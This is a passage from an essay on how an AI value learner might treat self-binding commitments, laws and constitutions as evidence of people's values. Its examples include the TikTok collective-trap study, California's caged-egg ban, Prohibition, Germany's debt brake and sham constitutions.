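The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this pattern in experiments published in 2014. In one, some participants read about a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Others read about a man who believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Participants' answers depended on their own politics. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to locate the true self in whichever side of the man accepted homosexuality. This suggests that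 people don't simply identify the true self with considered beliefs, since they would then have chosen the belief in both stories. Participants in the series also tended to think that a change for the better revealed who someone really was more than a change for the worse did.

Approval might still be a rough guide to what people value, if most people value good things. But when liberals and conservatives disagree about the same man, approval misleads at least one group. Holton has a related worry that readers judge Huck after many pages about his friendship with Jim, so it is hard to be sure which part of the story produces their verdict. For a value learner, the practical danger is in the training data. If developers ask people which of two conflicting acts shows what someone really wants, the answers will partly reflect the respondents' own values. The same habit may partly explain the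 dispute between Caplan and Alexander over which part of the mind to believe.

### Refusing to choose between the two selves

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would avoid the search for a true self. O'Donoghue and Rabin trust the advance choice over the later one, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that someone could just as well distrust it, because people make it with detachment and may intellectualize what they will want. The pattern of choices can't show which view is correct. So they count the choices made in both situations unless there is a separate reason to exclude one. They call one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

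An invented example with three drinks shows how this works.

| When the person chooses | Tea or wine | Wine or whiskey | Tea or whiskey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning, for the week ahead | Tea | Wine | Tea |
| Nine in the evening | Wine | Wine | Tea |

The person never chooses whiskey over tea or wine, so the assistant can safely leave it off the list. It can't rank tea and wine, because the person chooses each over the other once. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, if the record covers every combination of options, such rankings never form a cycle, so an adviser who follows them can't lead someone through a series of supposed improvements back to where they started.

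The economist Robert Sugden objects that most attempts to correct people's choices rely on an invented rational agent inside each person, with its own hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives this criticism if we rethink what a measure of welfare is for.

The drawback is that the method gives no answer in the cases where the drinker wants help. Bernheim and Rangel do let an analyst set a choice aside if there is evidence, beyond the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. If the drinker tells themselves every evening that they will stop after one glass, but always finishes the bottle, that is a reason to discount the evening choice. The rule doesn't depend on which choice came first, so it can also count against a commitment, for instance if the woman with anorexia believes that she is in no danger.

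### The weakest premise

The argument is appealing partly because "endorse" can mean two things. If people endorse whatever they approve of when they stop to think, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the third is false, because Huck approves of turning Jim in and the woman approves of starving. If people endorse only what they would stand by after careful thought and with the facts in front of them, the third premise is a reasonable normative assumption, though the nobleman's case shows that it must specify a date. But the second premise is then the weakest of the three, because the thinking people do before they bind themselves may fall far short of that standard, and the commitment looks the same either way.

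A binding act is better evidence of what a person values than the act it prevents if the person understood the consequences, was free to question the rule, and endorses it again whenever the temptation has passed. A learner can investigate these conditions without first judging the rule, by finding out what the person believed, what would have happened to them if they had refused, and what they say once the temptation has passed. The drinker meets all three conditions if they know what wine does to them, live among people who don't mind whether they drink, and are glad of the lock every morning. The woman with anorexia may not understand the consequences, and someone who took a vow out of shame was not free to question it.

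When a commitment fails, the behavior it was meant to prevent isn't automatically good evidence of what the person values. Huck's resolution to turn Jim in was a poor guide to what he would have valued on reflection, and so was the pleasure he took in the candlestick.

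## When a law is self-binding and when it binds other people

A drinker who gives away the key to their wine cellar restrains only themselves. If their town votes to close its bars at ten, the law also restrains late drinkers who voted against it. Some of the people who voted for it drink late and want help to stop, while others never go to bars. Before a value learner can treat such a law as a commitment, it has to determine how many of the people the law restrains wanted the restraint.

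A self-binding law mainly restrains the people who adopted it, and they adopted it for that purpose. An other-binding law mainly restrains other people. Most laws are somewhere in between, so the same statute can be good evidence of one group's values and no evidence of another's.

### Ulysses and the constitution

People have compared constitutions to the ropes around Ulysses for centuries. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes an early example from Spinoza, who wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even the kings could not repeal established laws. Spinoza thought that kings follow Ulysses's example when they tell their judges to apply the law even against the kings' own orders. On this view, a people adopts a constitution while calm, to protect itself from unwise decisions it expects to make later. A bill of rights would then be excellent evidence of a nation's values,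 for the same reasons that the key is good evidence of the drinker's.

In 1979, Elster came close to saying that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making, a view he later gave up. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the change to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors try to restrain others, never themselves. Elster thinks Seip's claim goes too far but is closer to the truth than the earlier view, since even Ulysses restrained others when he put wax in his rowers' ears.

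At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, James Madison gave a clear example of binding others. He predicted that poor people might one day outnumber the comfortable and "secretly sigh for a more equal distribution" of life's blessings (quoted in Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997, *Institutional commitments and democracy*). He saw the Senate as a safeguard against this. The delegates were restraining voters poorer than themselves, many of them not yet born, rather than protecting themselves from a temptation to redistribute their own property.

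Elster also came to doubt that constitutions bind at all. The drinker can give the key to a friend, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments, except perhaps international lenders. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids any change to certain fundamental articles, but on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading, politicians could get around this by amending Article 79 first.

### A divided public is not a weak-willed person

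*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out a deeper objection from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, then argues against it. Ulysses is one man, lucid before he hears the Sirens and enchanted while he hears them, so it is clear which of his orders should count. A democratic people is divided both before and after it adopts a constitution, mostly in good faith. If 60% favor a right in one decade and 45% in the next, the balance of opinion has changed, but people haven't necessarily become less rational. Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as what the people really want and the later one as a lapse.

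Panics do happen, but Waldron points out that they are short, and a rule that delays legislation would deal with them. He also contrasts Ulysses, who gave his crew precise instructions, with judges, who have to interpret abstract principles, such as equality, on which people disagree. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a 2026 essay that shares Elster's title, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc begins by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, they know because he told them in advance, but judges have only a text, often written by people long dead.

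Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also make a parliament incompatible with self-government, since elected representatives are a tiny minority who use their own judgment too. Waldron doesn't accept that conclusion. Kis argues that even perfectly rational people could bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. A constitution can therefore be self-binding without anyone being weak-willed.

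Stephen Holmes made a related argument in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* (1988), where he asks how government by consent can be compatible with rules that are deliberately hard to change. He answers that a crowd of individuals can't decide anything together until they settle how to decide. In a line that Sánchez-Cuenca quotes, Holmes writes that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands". Some restraints therefore create the power they seem to limit, much as the rules of grammar make it possible to speak.

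That is a good defense of having a constitution, but it also means that parts of the constitution are weaker evidence of values. People who agree on almost nothing else still need a way to count votes. A rule that the candidate with the most votes becomes president may show little more than that they wanted some rule. Sánchez-Cuenca also observes that a rule can be necessary for democracy without having to be hard to change. People who make such a rule hard to change may be protecting an arrangement that suits them.

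### A test in degrees

Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the difference between the two kinds of law with two invented governments. One is fanatically religious and writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. The other adds a constitutional ban on subsidies to state-owned companies, because it knows it will be tempted to rescue them. Both have made their rule hard to repeal, but only the second has restrained itself. The religious government has no wish to open shops on Sundays, and it uses the constitution to restrain shopkeepers and future governments.

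A learner can place a real law between these two by checking three things. The most important is how much the people who adopted the law overlap with the people it restrains. The overall vote doesn't show this overlap. In the invented example below, two towns, each with 1,000 voters, pass the ten o'clock closing rule with 70% of the vote.

| | Late drinkers voting yes | Other residents voting yes | Total |
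|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 280 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 700 |
| Southtown | 120 of 400 | 580 of 600 | 700 |

In Northtown, 70% of the late drinkers accepted the restraint. In Southtown only 30% did, and their neighbors outvoted the rest. A learner that read only the statutes would find the same law in both towns. It could tell the two cases apart with a survey asking people how they voted and how late they drink.

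It also matters whether a law's supporters meant to restrain themselves. Drivers who vote for a fuel tax to repair the roads will drive a little less, but that doesn't show they were struggling to drive less. Debates and campaign leaflets give some evidence of the aim, although politicians have reasons to describe it flatteringly. Exemptions may be better evidence. If a town council closes every bar except the one in the council building, its members probably weren't trying to limit their own drinking.

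The difficulty of repeal is harder to interpret. If a law restrains the people who adopt it, making it hard to repeal is like choosing a hard commitment over a soft one, and strengthens the evidence about their values. If it restrains other people, the difficulty of repeal only shows how much the adopters wanted to restrain them. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that whatever makes a rule hard to escape usually makes it hard to adopt, so politicians often end up with a weak one. In 1985, for example, the US Congress passed an ordinary law that was supposed to balance the budget by 1991, but it exempted important programs from the automatic cuts and changed the schedule in 1987. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

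A learner can also infer less from the survival of an old law if the law is hard to repeal. Suppose an ordinary statute has a 90% chance of surviving a decade if most people still support it and a 30% chance if they don't. Its survival then favors continued support by a likelihood ratio of 3. For an article of the constitution, the probabilities might be 99% and 90%, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. As Sánchez-Cuenca says of constitutions, people may go along with one simply because replacing it would be too hard.

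### Three reasons to vote for the same rule

Even when people vote to restrain themselves, they may not be fighting temptation. Three residents might vote to close the bars at ten for different reasons. Ana stays until midnight most nights and regrets it every morning. Ben also stays until midnight, but only because his colleagues do and he worries about what he would miss if he left. Carla lives above a bar, doesn't drink, and wants to sleep.

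Ana is in the drinker's position. Ben is in a collective trap, where each person takes part because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did. Carla is restraining other people. If a bartender offered to refuse each of them service after ten, Ana might accept. Ben would refuse because he would be the only one at home, and Carla would have no use for the offer. The checks in earlier sections, which looked for people who restrict themselves privately and at their own expense, would therefore find Ana but miss Ben. A learner that modeled only temptation might classify Ben as a hypocrite because he refuses the bartender's offer, votes for early closing and stays until midnight.

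### What students would pay to switch off TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for people like Ben among American college students. In July 2023 they asked students who used TikTok how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $55. The researchers planned to pay a randomly chosen student at each university to deactivate, so the answers had real consequences.

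They then described a much larger study, which they would run at a university if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. First they asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts if all the other participants had been offered money to do the same. The average fell to $39. Finally, they asked each student to choose between leaving things as they were and deactivating all participating students' accounts, including their own, for four weeks. The average user would pay $24 to have everyone deactivate, and about 60% of users would pay something.

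Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. Write u(1, X) for a student's utility from using TikTok when a share X of the others use it, u(0, X) for their utility from staying off it, and set u(0, 0), a campus without TikTok, at zero. The usual measure of what a product is worth to someone is

u(1, X) − u(0, X),

which is the $55. It compares using TikTok with being left out. The value of TikTok's existence to a user is u(1, X) alone, which is about −$24. It follows that u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −$79. If we treat the three averages as the answers of one typical user, we can fill in the whole game.

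| | Others use TikTok | Others are off it |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| The student is off it | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, this student is better off using TikTok, by $55 in the first column and $39 in the second. Yet everyone would be better off if nobody used it than if everybody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two selfish people on the lake, except that here the loss comes mostly from being left out. The table is only approximate, because the offer of money would not have persuaded every other student to leave. The table also shows that a voluntary agreement would be unstable, because the average user would want to stay on TikTok even after the others had left. That user would, however, give up their own account to get everyone else off.

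So a student can scroll through TikTok every evening and vote to ban it from campus without contradiction. The student would rather be on TikTok if everyone else is, but would prefer that nobody were. Since both acts come from the same preferences, a learner shouldn't try to decide which one is sincere. It should use the $55 figure when advising one student about their own phone, and the $24 figure when predicting whether a campus would welcome a ban.

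The test of overlap depends on whose valuations go into the average. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that students, including those who don't use TikTok, would pay an average of $43 to have it deactivated across campus. The average is $24 among users alone, who would lose their own accounts. Some non-users may feel left out, but they wouldn't have to give anything up, so their support isn't self-restraint.

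Not every user is trapped. On Instagram, where students needed to be paid $47 to deactivate on their own, the average user would pay only $6 to have everyone deactivate, and fewer than half (46%) would pay anything. Only 57% of TikTok users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the platform more. Among Instagram users, 57% of those willing to take part said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 39% of the unwilling. This gap suggests that the averages overstate how many students feel trapped, though 39% is still a large share.

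To check whether students might just like the idea of shutting down any app, Bursztyn and colleagues asked users of navigation apps such as Google Maps the same questions. These students still placed a large positive value on the apps when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. When the researchers asked social media users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, so Ana's problem exists among students as well as Ben's.

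### Smokers and smoke-free pubs

Smoking restrictions look more like Ana's case, because many smokers want to stop. In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs. Few Irish smokers supported a total ban in pubs before it took effect, but many more did afterward.

The ban was mostly other-binding when it began, both by the test of overlap and by its main stated aim, which was to protect bar staff from other people's smoke. The later rise in smokers' support is therefore better evidence of their values than the law's adoption. The smokers who came round resemble the savers in the Philippines who left their money locked up for another term once they knew what that was like. Some may have come round because they smoked less, others because they liked the cleaner air, and others because they got used to a rule they couldn't change. To separate these explanations, a learner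 could compare smokers who had tried to quit with those who had no wish to. The ban can help only the first group resist temptation, so if support rose equally in both groups, self-control is probably not the reason.

### Voters who ban the eggs they buy

In November 2018, 61% of California voters approved Proposition 12, a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, although cage-free eggs made up only 14% of egg consumption (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025, *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*). Ten years earlier, about 63% had supported a measure against small cages when 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from hens kept in them (Lusk, *Why don't people vote like they shop?*).

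A ban on caged eggs makes eggs more expensive for the people who vote for it, so their vote isn't a free way to feel virtuous. Vukina and colleagues show that a person with one consistent set of preferences can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Suppose a shopper would pay 2 cents to spare hens from producing a dozen eggs in cages. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost about $1 more per dozen, so buying them would be a bad deal for this shopper. A ban would also cost the shopper $1 per dozen, but if it applied to 1,000 shoppers who each buy a dozen, it would spare hens from producing 1,000 dozen eggs in cages, which is worth 1,000 × 2 cents = $20 to this shopper.

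In general, if λ is what someone would pay to keep one dozen eggs cage-free, p₂ − p₁ is the price difference, and N₁ is the number of other people buying caged eggs, then the person

- buys cage-free eggs if λ > p₂ − p₁, and
- supports the ban if λ > (p₂ − p₁)/(1 + N₁).

With 999 other shoppers, the second threshold is 0.1 cents. The purchase shows that λ is below $1 and the vote shows that it is above 0.1 cents, so a learner can infer more from both acts than from either alone. But the upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one, and in a state with millions of shoppers the lower limit is practically zero. On this model, the vote shows that concern for hens is widespread but doesn't show that it is strong.

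In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (2019), Paul, Lusk and colleagues had people buy a snack with real money and then vote on whether to ban snacks containing eggs from caged hens. In the basic version, about 80% of those who had just chosen a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban. These votes could not have come from vegans and other people who don't buy eggs. Some participants may not have known what they were buying, but Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that even when the labels were clear, the vote for the ban exceeded the market share of cage-free snacks by 15 to 20 percentage points.

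If people vote for bans because a ban affects more hens than one purchase does, the gap between voting and buying should be wider in larger groups. Lusk and colleagues had people vote in groups of about 5 or about 50, and the gap was wider in the small groups. Vukina and colleagues, using real votes and supermarket purchases, found that the gap depends on the price difference and on how much people's concern for animals varies, as their model implies. The laboratory groups may have been too small and artificial to reproduce a state election, but their result was still the opposite of what the theory predicts. Lusk's remaining explanation is that people may be more public-minded when they vote than when they shop. If so, no single λ describes them, and a learner has to decide whether it is serving someone as a voter or as a shopper. For example, an assistant that orders someone's groceries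 probably shouldn't buy the expensive eggs without asking.

The ban did restrain the people who voted for it. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing once only the more expensive ones remained. In California, nearly everyone who votes also eats eggs, so the overlap is large. But the aim was to change how farmers treat hens, and farmers have to pay for new barns whether or not they voted for the law. If a court struck down the law, that also wouldn't be evidence that Californians had stopped caring about hens. A federal judge has allowed the US government's challenge to a California egg law to proceed, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*.

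### Prohibition and its repeal

US alcohol prohibition mostly bound people other than those who adopted it, though people often describe it as a nation's failed attempt to control itself. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. Members of Congress and state legislators adopted it without a national popular vote, and many of its supporters were already teetotal. Much of the campaign was about other people's drinking, such as that of husbands who spent their wages in saloons. The amendment didn't ban drinking itself, so even supporters who drank could keep their own access to alcohol if they had enough money to stock up before the deadline.

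Some supporters were surely drinkers who hoped that closing the saloons would help them. A learner that could identify their votes should treat those votes much as it treats the drinker's key, but it can't tell from the amendment as a whole how many such supporters there were.

Repealing Prohibition required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so its survival through the 1920s is weak evidence of continued support. The repeal in December 1933 is much better evidence that opinion had turned, because its supporters had to meet those requirements. Americans may have changed their minds because of experience rather than temptation. They had by then seen bootlegging and gang violence, and during the Depression the government badly needed the taxes on alcohol. People who drop a rule after learning what it does may be showing better judgment than when they adopted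 it. Some states and counties kept their own bans after 1933, so a learner could compare places that stayed dry with places that didn't, instead of looking for a single American view of alcohol.

### Germany's debt brake

A limit on government borrowing is a more natural case of self-binding, since politicians often want to spend now and let their successors pay. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, says that governments have a selfish reason for such restraint, since they can borrow more cheaply if lenders trust them to repay. But Sánchez-Cuenca, writing about attempts to add a balanced-budget rule to the US Constitution, argues that the real aim was to constrain people who think deficits can be harmless or even necessary.

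Germany's "debt brake", which its parliament added to the constitution in 2009, is both self-binding and binding on other people. It limits the federal government's structural deficit, the part not caused by a weak economy, to 0.35% of GDP. The two largest parties adopted it together and could expect to govern under it, so the people who made the rule overlapped considerably with the people it bound. They plainly meant it as a restraint, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It also bound parties that had voted against it and future voters who might prefer new railways to low debt.

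In March 2025 parliament loosened the debt brake. It exempted most defense spending above 1% of GDP and allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The Christian Democrats, who had just won an election after promising to keep the brake, voted for the change. The vote took place in the outgoing parliament because parties that might have blocked the change would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

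The haste and the broken promise suggest that the 2025 amendment was Ulysses begging his crew to untie him. But the politicians gave a reason that didn't exist in 2009, that Germany could no longer rely on the United States to defend Europe, and they kept a limit on most other borrowing. Waldron's objection also applies, because the people who voted in 2009 and in 2025 were largely different and many had never agreed about debt. The amendment is good evidence that a large majority of the outgoing parliament put defense and infrastructure above the old limit. It doesn't show that German politicians had stopped valuing restraint, and it is even weaker evidence about the public, which didn't vote on either change.

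### Social media bans for children

When a law bans minors from social media, none of the people who lose their accounts can vote on it. Australia's ban, which took effect in December 2025, requires platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Adults adopted it, so it is evidence of what adults want for children. A learner that took it as evidence of what 14-year-olds value would be treating them like the late drinkers of Southtown, except that the 14-year-olds had no vote.

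Parents are partly binding themselves, though, even if they aren't the ones using the apps. A mother who gives her son an account because all his friends have one may be relieved when none of them can. If she had refused earlier, he would have been the only one left out. If many parents are in this position, the law lets them all refuse at once.

The children may be in the same trap. Bursztyn and colleagues include limits on children's use among the policies that their findings could support, but everyone in their main sample was between 18 and 30. Younger teenagers might answer differently, and researchers could ask them the same questions. If 14-year-olds would need money to quit on their own but would pay to have their whole school quit, then the ban matches something they want, although they had no part in adopting it. Asking them at 18 whether they are glad of the ban would be less useful,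 because it would then restrain only younger children and they could support it without giving up anything themselves.

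## What laws and constitutions reveal about a population's values

Californians voted on the egg ban directly, but legislators pass most laws. A value learner that uses statutes as evidence of a population's values therefore has to account for how often legislators pass the laws most people want, as well as whether those laws are self-binding. Johnston's advice to learn from legislation instead of conduct, for example, depends on an effective democratic process.

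### Laws as signals of approval

In *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams gave a reason to expect laws to reflect public attitudes. His theory helps explain why people often obey laws that nobody enforces. If a town bans smoking at bus stops but the police never fine anyone, some smokers will still stop, because they learned from the ban that more of their neighbors mind the smoke than they had realized.

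This explanation assumes that people want approval but aren't sure what others approve of. It also assumes that legislators want approval, since they need votes, and that they know more than most people about public attitudes. Under these assumptions, a new law signals what the public approves of. Even if they are true, the smoking ban is evidence of a standard that neighbors hold one another to, and some of its supporters may be happy to smoke at home.

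Each assumption sometimes fails. A teenager who mainly wants to impress other smokers may enjoy smoking at the bus stop more after the ban. People already know that their neighbors disapprove of murder, so they learn nothing new about their neighbors' attitudes from a law against it. These failures mostly affect whether people change their behavior. The assumption about legislators matters most for a value learner, because without it a law need not reflect public attitudes.

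*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) tested whether legislators vote the way their constituents would. In 23 US states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. For 33 laws challenged this way, on subjects from same-sex marriage to hunting wolves from aircraft, Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by legislators with how their districts later voted on the same law. Legislators voted the same way as their districts 66% of the time.

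Matsusaka found no reliable sign that legislators matched their district's opinion more often when they faced a close election or heavy media coverage, or less often when term limits prevented them from running again, as would be expected if they were seeking approval. When legislators' ideology conflicted with their district's opinion, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Some may also have misjudged what their constituents wanted, which other studies have found to be fairly common.

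Laws can still reflect public attitudes without McAdams's mechanism, because voters tend to elect people who already agree with them. But several laws passed by the same majority are far from independent evidence of those attitudes, since they all largely reflect which party won the last election.

The theory also implies a risk of double counting. If people smoke less because they learned from the ban that others disapprove, the ban and the drop in smoking aren't two separate signs that the town dislikes smoking. The law may even have created some of the dislike. Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, suggests that taxes on products such as tobacco and alcohol may make people disapprove of those products over time.

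### How much a learner can infer from one law

Suppose a law can take only two forms, such as allowing or banning smoking in bars, and that it matches the majority's view in a fraction c of cases, whichever view that is. The probability of a ban is then c if most people want one and 1 − c if most people don't, so the likelihood ratio is

c / (1 − c).

If laws match majority opinion half the time (c = 0.5), the ratio is 1 and a law gives no evidence of what the majority wants. If c is 0.7, the ratio is about 2.3, close to the 2.1 we calculated for the Filipino smokers who signed a contract to quit. Laws would have to match majority opinion about 91% of the time for the ratio to reach 10, the value we assumed for the cellar key.

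Laws in the American states often conflict with majority opinion. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), estimated public support for 39 policies in each state and found that the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. Matsusaka studied ten high-profile issues in all 50 states and found a match in 59% of cases. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* confirms with newer data that the gap between law and opinion persists, although it has shrunk somewhat on seven prominent questions of health and immigration policy.

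Lax and Phillips also found that states were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, which is compatible with their main result. Suppose a policy has 55% support in five states and 80% support in five others. If one of the 55% states and four of the 80% states adopt it, the law matches majority opinion in only half of the ten states. Yet adoption is four times as likely at 80% support as at 55%, so it is evidence of the higher level of support. A learner that uses laws only to infer what the majority wants would miss good evidence about how large the majority is.

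All these estimates use polls or referendums to measure what people want. A learner that has the same poll doesn't need the law to learn what the majority thinks. Laws are more useful where nobody ran a poll, as in past centuries, or where a poll covered only the general idea. Legislators aren't always to blame when a law and a poll differ. Matsusaka notes that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote poorly, perhaps because voters learn more during the campaign.

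The 33 laws in the referendum study give a more direct check, since voters decided on the exact text that legislators had passed. They upheld 18, only slightly more than half. But people collect signatures mainly against laws they expect to defeat, so voters would probably have upheld a larger share of ordinary laws.

### Whose opinions laws match

A law that doesn't match majority opinion may match the views of another group. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and which of them happened within four years. A change had an 18% chance of happening when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four in five did. Once they had accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the support of average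 Americans made almost no difference to the chance, which stayed near 30%.

On these figures, a proposal is 45/18 = 2.5 times as likely to become law when support among the affluent is strong as when it is weak. It is 55/82, or about 0.67, times as likely to fail, so the absence of a law is weaker evidence in the other direction. Since most proposals fail even when they are popular, a learner should be careful about inferring from the absence of a law that people don't want what it would require.

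The result about average citizens started an argument that has lasted more than a decade. Bashir (2015) and several others thought it exaggerated the difference between income groups. "Affluent" here means people at the 90th percentile of income. According to Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, a family at that level made just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Affluent people's opinions on the proposals correlated at 0.94 with those of people in the middle.

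Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that average citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent happen to want it too. That would be a serious flaw in American democracy, but it matters less to a value learner, which can learn from laws that match people's values even if those values didn't cause the laws. If the two groups nearly always agree, a law passed to please the affluent is still evidence of what average citizens want.

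*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examines who gets their way when the rich and the middle class disagree about policy. *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies* reports the result as roughly 53% for the rich and 47% for the middle class. If a learner knows only that the two groups disagreed about a law, the outcome therefore favors the rich having wanted it by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

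Gilens also tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this method misled researchers for 20 years. A reader's comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, illustrates part of the problem with an example in which legislators weigh rich and poor equally.

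| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four proposals, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises. But a researcher who looks only at B and C, where the groups disagree, will find a 50% chance of adoption whether 30% or 70% of the poor are in favor, and may conclude that legislators ignore the poor.

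In Gilens's real data, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support. Those proposals tended to have less support among the poor. When Enns analyzed them separately from the proposals that the poor liked more, proposals with more support were more likely to be adopted in both sets. Combining the sets hid this trend, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

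Gelman asked whether this changes the political conclusion, since proposals still do better when the affluent like them more. Enns answered that this is true even of proposals that most affluent people oppose, provided the poor oppose them even more, and it's hard to see how that benefits the affluent. He thinks the groups' opinions are too similar to show whom legislators respond to. He found that support among the public as a whole predicts policy about as well as business groups' positions do. None of this applies to billionaires, whose opinions the surveys didn't measure, or to proposals not prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

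European studies also find that laws follow public opinion, but that the rich have some advantage. *The Opinion-Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov) reports a strong link between opinion and policy in 31 democracies. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2021) reports that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden matched the preferences of the affluent much better than those of other citizens. That study used Gilens's approach, so it may have the same problem.

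*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) measured more directly how often people got the policy they preferred, using about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries. The rich did slightly better than the middle class, who did slightly better than the poor. PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* points out that differences between countries were larger than those between rich and poor within them. A learner should therefore estimate c separately for each country. It can't easily predict how much a country's policies favor the rich, because Persson and Sundell found no systematic link with economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or voter turnout.

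### Sham constitutions

Constitutions seem to be better evidence of values, since their drafters often list the rights they consider most important. But rulers can list rights they don't intend to respect. *Sham Constitutions* (Law and Versteeg, 2013) compares the rights in the world's constitutions with governments' records over about three decades, and defines a sham constitution as one that promises rights the state does not respect. Conversely, Australia has no national bill of rights, yet Australians have more freedom of speech than people in many countries whose constitutions guarantee it.

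In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg tested whether writing a right into a constitution changes what governments do, using data on six political rights in 186 countries. Governments treated people better where the constitution protected rights that people exercise through organizations, such as forming a political party or a trade union. Rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech, made no detectable difference. The same two researchers found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture reduce torture. Their explanation is that a union has members, money and lawyers to defend its right to exist, while a person the police have tortured may have no one to defend them.

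A government may respect a written right because a well-organized group was able to insist on it, so its compliance doesn't show that the public values that right more than other rights. Ignoring a written right is strong evidence about the government but much weaker evidence about the people it governs.

Even an insincere promise is evidence of what somebody values, because rulers have little reason to promise things that nobody wants. The 1936 Soviet constitution guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, shortly before Stalin's police shot more than 600,000 people in two years. The guarantee is very poor evidence of Stalin's own values, but better evidence that he expected it to please Soviet citizens or sympathizers abroad.

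Suppose rulers promise free speech 90% of the time when their audience values it, and 45% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because they sometimes copy other constitutions. A promise of free speech is then twice as likely if the audience values it, a likelihood ratio of 2. If nearly every new constitution includes the same list of rights, the ratio falls toward 1. The learner also has to work out who the audience was. A government that needs foreign loans may write a bill of rights for its lenders, and the bill would then be evidence of what people in other countries value.

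Someone who locks their liquor cabinet in secret isn't trying to impress anyone, so the act is evidence of what they value. A public promise is poor evidence of the values of the person who makes it, because it may be meant to impress other people, but it can be good evidence of what those people value.

### Old clauses

Some constitutional clauses express the sincere views of people who are long dead. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions happen to last about 19 years on average. Many are therefore newer than people might assume, but those that survive can contain very old rules.

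Alabama's 1901 constitution banned marriage between Black and white people. The US Supreme Court made such bans unenforceable in 1967, but Alabama's stayed in the text until 2000. Removing it took a statewide vote and would have changed nothing in practice, so it could have survived with almost any level of public support. The vote in 2000 was much better evidence of that support, with about 60% of voters choosing to delete the ban and about 40% choosing to keep it.

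A clause that survives a real chance of repeal is usually better evidence of people's current values than one that was never challenged, but voters may have kept it for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2004 Alabamians narrowly refused to remove a passage requiring separate schools for white and Black children. The same amendment would have deleted a statement that the state doesn't guarantee a right to education, and opponents warned that judges would use this deletion to raise taxes. In 2012 voters rejected a version that kept the statement, and this time many Black leaders opposed the amendment because they wanted the statement gone. Neither result is good evidence that voters supported segregated schools. Alabamians approved a constitution without the passage in 2022.

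### Slavery and segregation

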